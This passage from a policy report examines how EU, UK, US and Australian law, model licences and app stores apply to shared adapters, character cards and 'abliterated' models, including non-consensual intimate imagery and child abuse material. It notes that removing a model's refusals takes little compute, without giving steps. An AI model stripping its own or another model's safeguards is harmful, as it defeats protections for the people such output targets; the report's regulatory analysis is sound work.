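- One-third of that is 2.4 × 10²³.
- The adapter took at most 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷.

The threshold is 500,000 times the compute the adapter used. If the adapter's maker can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. Even the lower one is about 70,000 times what the adapter used. Abliteration needs hardly any training, and a skill or character card needs none.

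The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let developers build on existing models without excessive paperwork. That makes sense for a hobbyist with a writing-style adapter, but the amount of compute used for a modification has little to do with how harmful it is. As Sokhansanj's example showed, removing a large model's safeguards can take little compute.

The Commission could still pursue someone who removes the refusals of a very capable model, because the compute test is only indicative and a significant change in systemic risk also counts. But the guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Someone who became a provider by modifying a model would mostly have to document the change. Developers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties, including testing the models and reducing their risks,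 even if they release the weights openly. The Commission has been able to enforce all these duties with fines since August 2, 2026.

### The EU ban on intimate-image systems

A much stricter EU rule, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), began to apply on December 2, 2026. It bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without explicit consent. Providers break it if they offer a system for that purpose. They also break it if such output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification" and they haven't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. Users break it only if they set out to make the material.

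The ban clearly covers a website built to undress people in photographs, but whether it covers a likeness adapter is less clear. The ban applies to AI *systems*, and an adapter can't produce a picture until somebody loads it into a model. The maker could argue that the file is only a component, while a regulator could reply that people know what an adapter with a pornographic title is for.

It is also unclear whether the developer of the base model is responsible for what the model produces with someone else's adapter. Loading a downloaded adapter takes a user a minute or two but changes the weights the model runs on. If a court considers that a significant technical modification, the developer isn't responsible for what the combination produces. Otherwise, the developer may have to guard against adapters that other people make. Under the regulation's preamble, the corrective measures expected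 of the developer depend on how it released the system, including whether it did so as open source.

The ban may also miss many private users. The AI Act's general definition of a *deployer*, its term for a user, excludes personal, non-professional activity, so criminal law would have to cover people who make such images at home. The ban does not cover language models that give harmful advice in text.

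It is too early to judge enforcement. According to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on banned practices don't cover the new bans, so providers can't use them to resolve borderline cases.

### UK and US laws

The UK government targeted tools more directly in its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. The bill created an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool made for producing child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Its definition of a tool included information in electronic form, which is wide enough to cover an adapter. The bill also extended an existing offence on written guides to child abuse, so that it would cover guides to making such images with AI. Provisions like these apply only once they come into force, which can be after Parliament passes them.

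Of the laws in the table, this one fits shared files best, because prosecutors wouldn't need to show that anyone had produced an image. It is also very narrow. It doesn't cover a general image model that someone misuses, because the model wasn't made for this purpose, and it doesn't cover fraud or violence.

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. The Act would cover a sexual image posted beside an adapter, but not the adapter itself, because it isn't an image. It also wouldn't cover making such images without showing them to anyone, because that isn't publishing.

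US states have concentrated on chatbots. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, counted almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states during 2026. By the end of July, 16 states had passed laws, mostly to reduce emotional harms such as dependence and self-harm, and ten of the bills that passed had specific provisions for minors. The commission links this focus on minors partly to a White House order that discouraged states from regulating AI too heavily but exempted child safety.

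California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, is typical in placing its duties on the operator. The operator must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and must remind users it knows are minors that they are talking to an AI. These provisions place no duties on users who write characters on the platform.

JCOTS considers it pointless to separate "AI companions" from ordinary chatbots that people use for companionship. This fits Liao and colleagues' finding that Grok did nearly as badly in tests as Character.AI's characters. If a law covers only products sold as companions, someone can load a shared romantic character into a general assistant and get much the same thing without the law's protections.

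### Australia and Hugging Face

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has gone furthest in regulating model repositories. Its *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) took effect in December 2024 and includes a category for "model distribution platforms". eSafety's *Fact sheet registration DIS Standard* (2024) defines these as services that make machine learning models available and let users upload them.

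After a consultation, eSafety had already dropped some requirements for hosts, including that they fund a programme of safety development and assess safer design features. Its *Post consultation changes to the DIS Standard* (2024) attributes the changes to feedback that some obligations were disproportionate and infeasible.

In November 2025, eSafety announced that it had warned Hugging Face about Australians downloading models from the site and using them to make child sexual exploitation material, some of it depicting real children. In response, the company changed its terms to require account holders to "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that an upload could generate such material or pro-terror material, as recorded in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Hugging Face must act on any breach it learns of, and eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it doesn't.

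The change makes uploaders responsible for prevention and the host responsible for enforcement. It applies to all uploads, including adapters and complete models, but addresses only those two kinds of unlawful material. According to eSafety's *Unlawful Material Codes and Standards* (2026), an internal brief from January, the regulator can't use these standards against systemic abuse of adults' images. The standards therefore offer little help to the women depicted in most likeness adapters. The brief counts the new terms as a success, along with two formal warnings to other companies.

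There is little sign that the new terms changed much on the site. In July 2026, AI Forensics found evidence of output moderation in only 3% of the Spaces it audited (tools that run on Hugging Face's website). According to Hassan's letter, the group reviewed nearly 500 Spaces and found none that moderated prompts or uploaded pictures. On the group's own test pages, 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor.

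Hugging Face reportedly answered that it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. AI Forensics then built a prototype that automatically tests each Space and identifies those that can produce intimate images. Even if the company is right about filtering, it could still test Spaces this way, because testing a tool before listing it takes far less work than checking every request.

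### Licences and app stores

Developers of open models can also set conditions in a licence. Stable Diffusion's original licence lists forbidden uses and requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass the list on. Meta's usage policy for Llama 3.2 also forbids people to remove the model's safety measures. But many open models, including the original Mistral 7B, have the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict what people use a model for. Their developers therefore have no usage rule to enforce against someone who abliterates one of these models.

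Licences seem to work best when a company runs the model. Stability AI, which created Stable Diffusion, prohibited sexually explicit output from July 31, 2025. The day before, Civitai stopped offering Stability AI's core models in its own image generator, according to its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). Civitai had a business to protect and could remove the models from a single service. To get thousands of home users to stop using the models, a developer would first have to find those users.

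Enforcement on repositories has been uneven. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that a Hugging Face co-founder removed a model that made China's president sing, saying it broke the terms of the underlying software and the site's own rule on impersonation. Similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. Abliterated versions of Llama models are easy to find on the site, which suggests that Meta rarely asks for their removal or its requests have little effect.

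Apple and Google can act against a service that depends on a phone app, and regulators can press them to do so. Apple's rules require apps with user-made content to filter objectionable material, take reports and let users block abusive people. In August 2025, the Australian regulator eSafety formally warned the owner of OmeTV, an app for video chats with random strangers, for failing to keep adults from contacting children. It then reminded Apple and Google of their own duties under Australian law. Both removed the app, and the owner later cut off all access from Australia, including through its website.

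A character platform with a popular app could face the same pressure. Adapters and character cards don't pass through an app store, so only the programs that load them are subject to this pressure. On an ordinary computer, people can install those programs from any source.

### Costs for other people

Duties on hosts and uploaders also affect people who have done nothing wrong. A hobbyist who uploads an image adapter to Hugging Face has to minimise the risk that it will produce child abuse material, but may have no legal way to test for this. The EU regulation partly addresses this problem by allowing for legitimate safety testing where national law does. Small developers would also benefit if hosts ran checks that don't generate images, such as the one by Suriyakumar and colleagues.

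JCOTS recommends that chatbot laws target design features instead of content. For characters, that would mean regulating features that prolong conversations while leaving writers free to create villains. This would spare most fan fiction, but it would not address an adapter whose only purpose is to remove refusals.

Stricter rules may also send people to other hosts. The users who saved Civitai's banned likeness models built a website for finding them. According to 404 Media, visitors can enter a model's name, its old address or the fingerprint of its file, and the site directs them to copies on Hugging Face. Hugging Face is also a large company that regulators can reach, but users may next move to a site that ignores regulators.

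In a later case against a "nudify" site that hadn't responded to eSafety, the regulator said it could order search engines to stop listing the site. It can't ban a service itself, but it can ask a court to do so after repeated violations if the service poses a significant risk to the community. Such an order would be reasonable against a site that exists to make fake nude images of people, but against a general repository it would also cut off researchers and everyone else who uses the ordinary models there.
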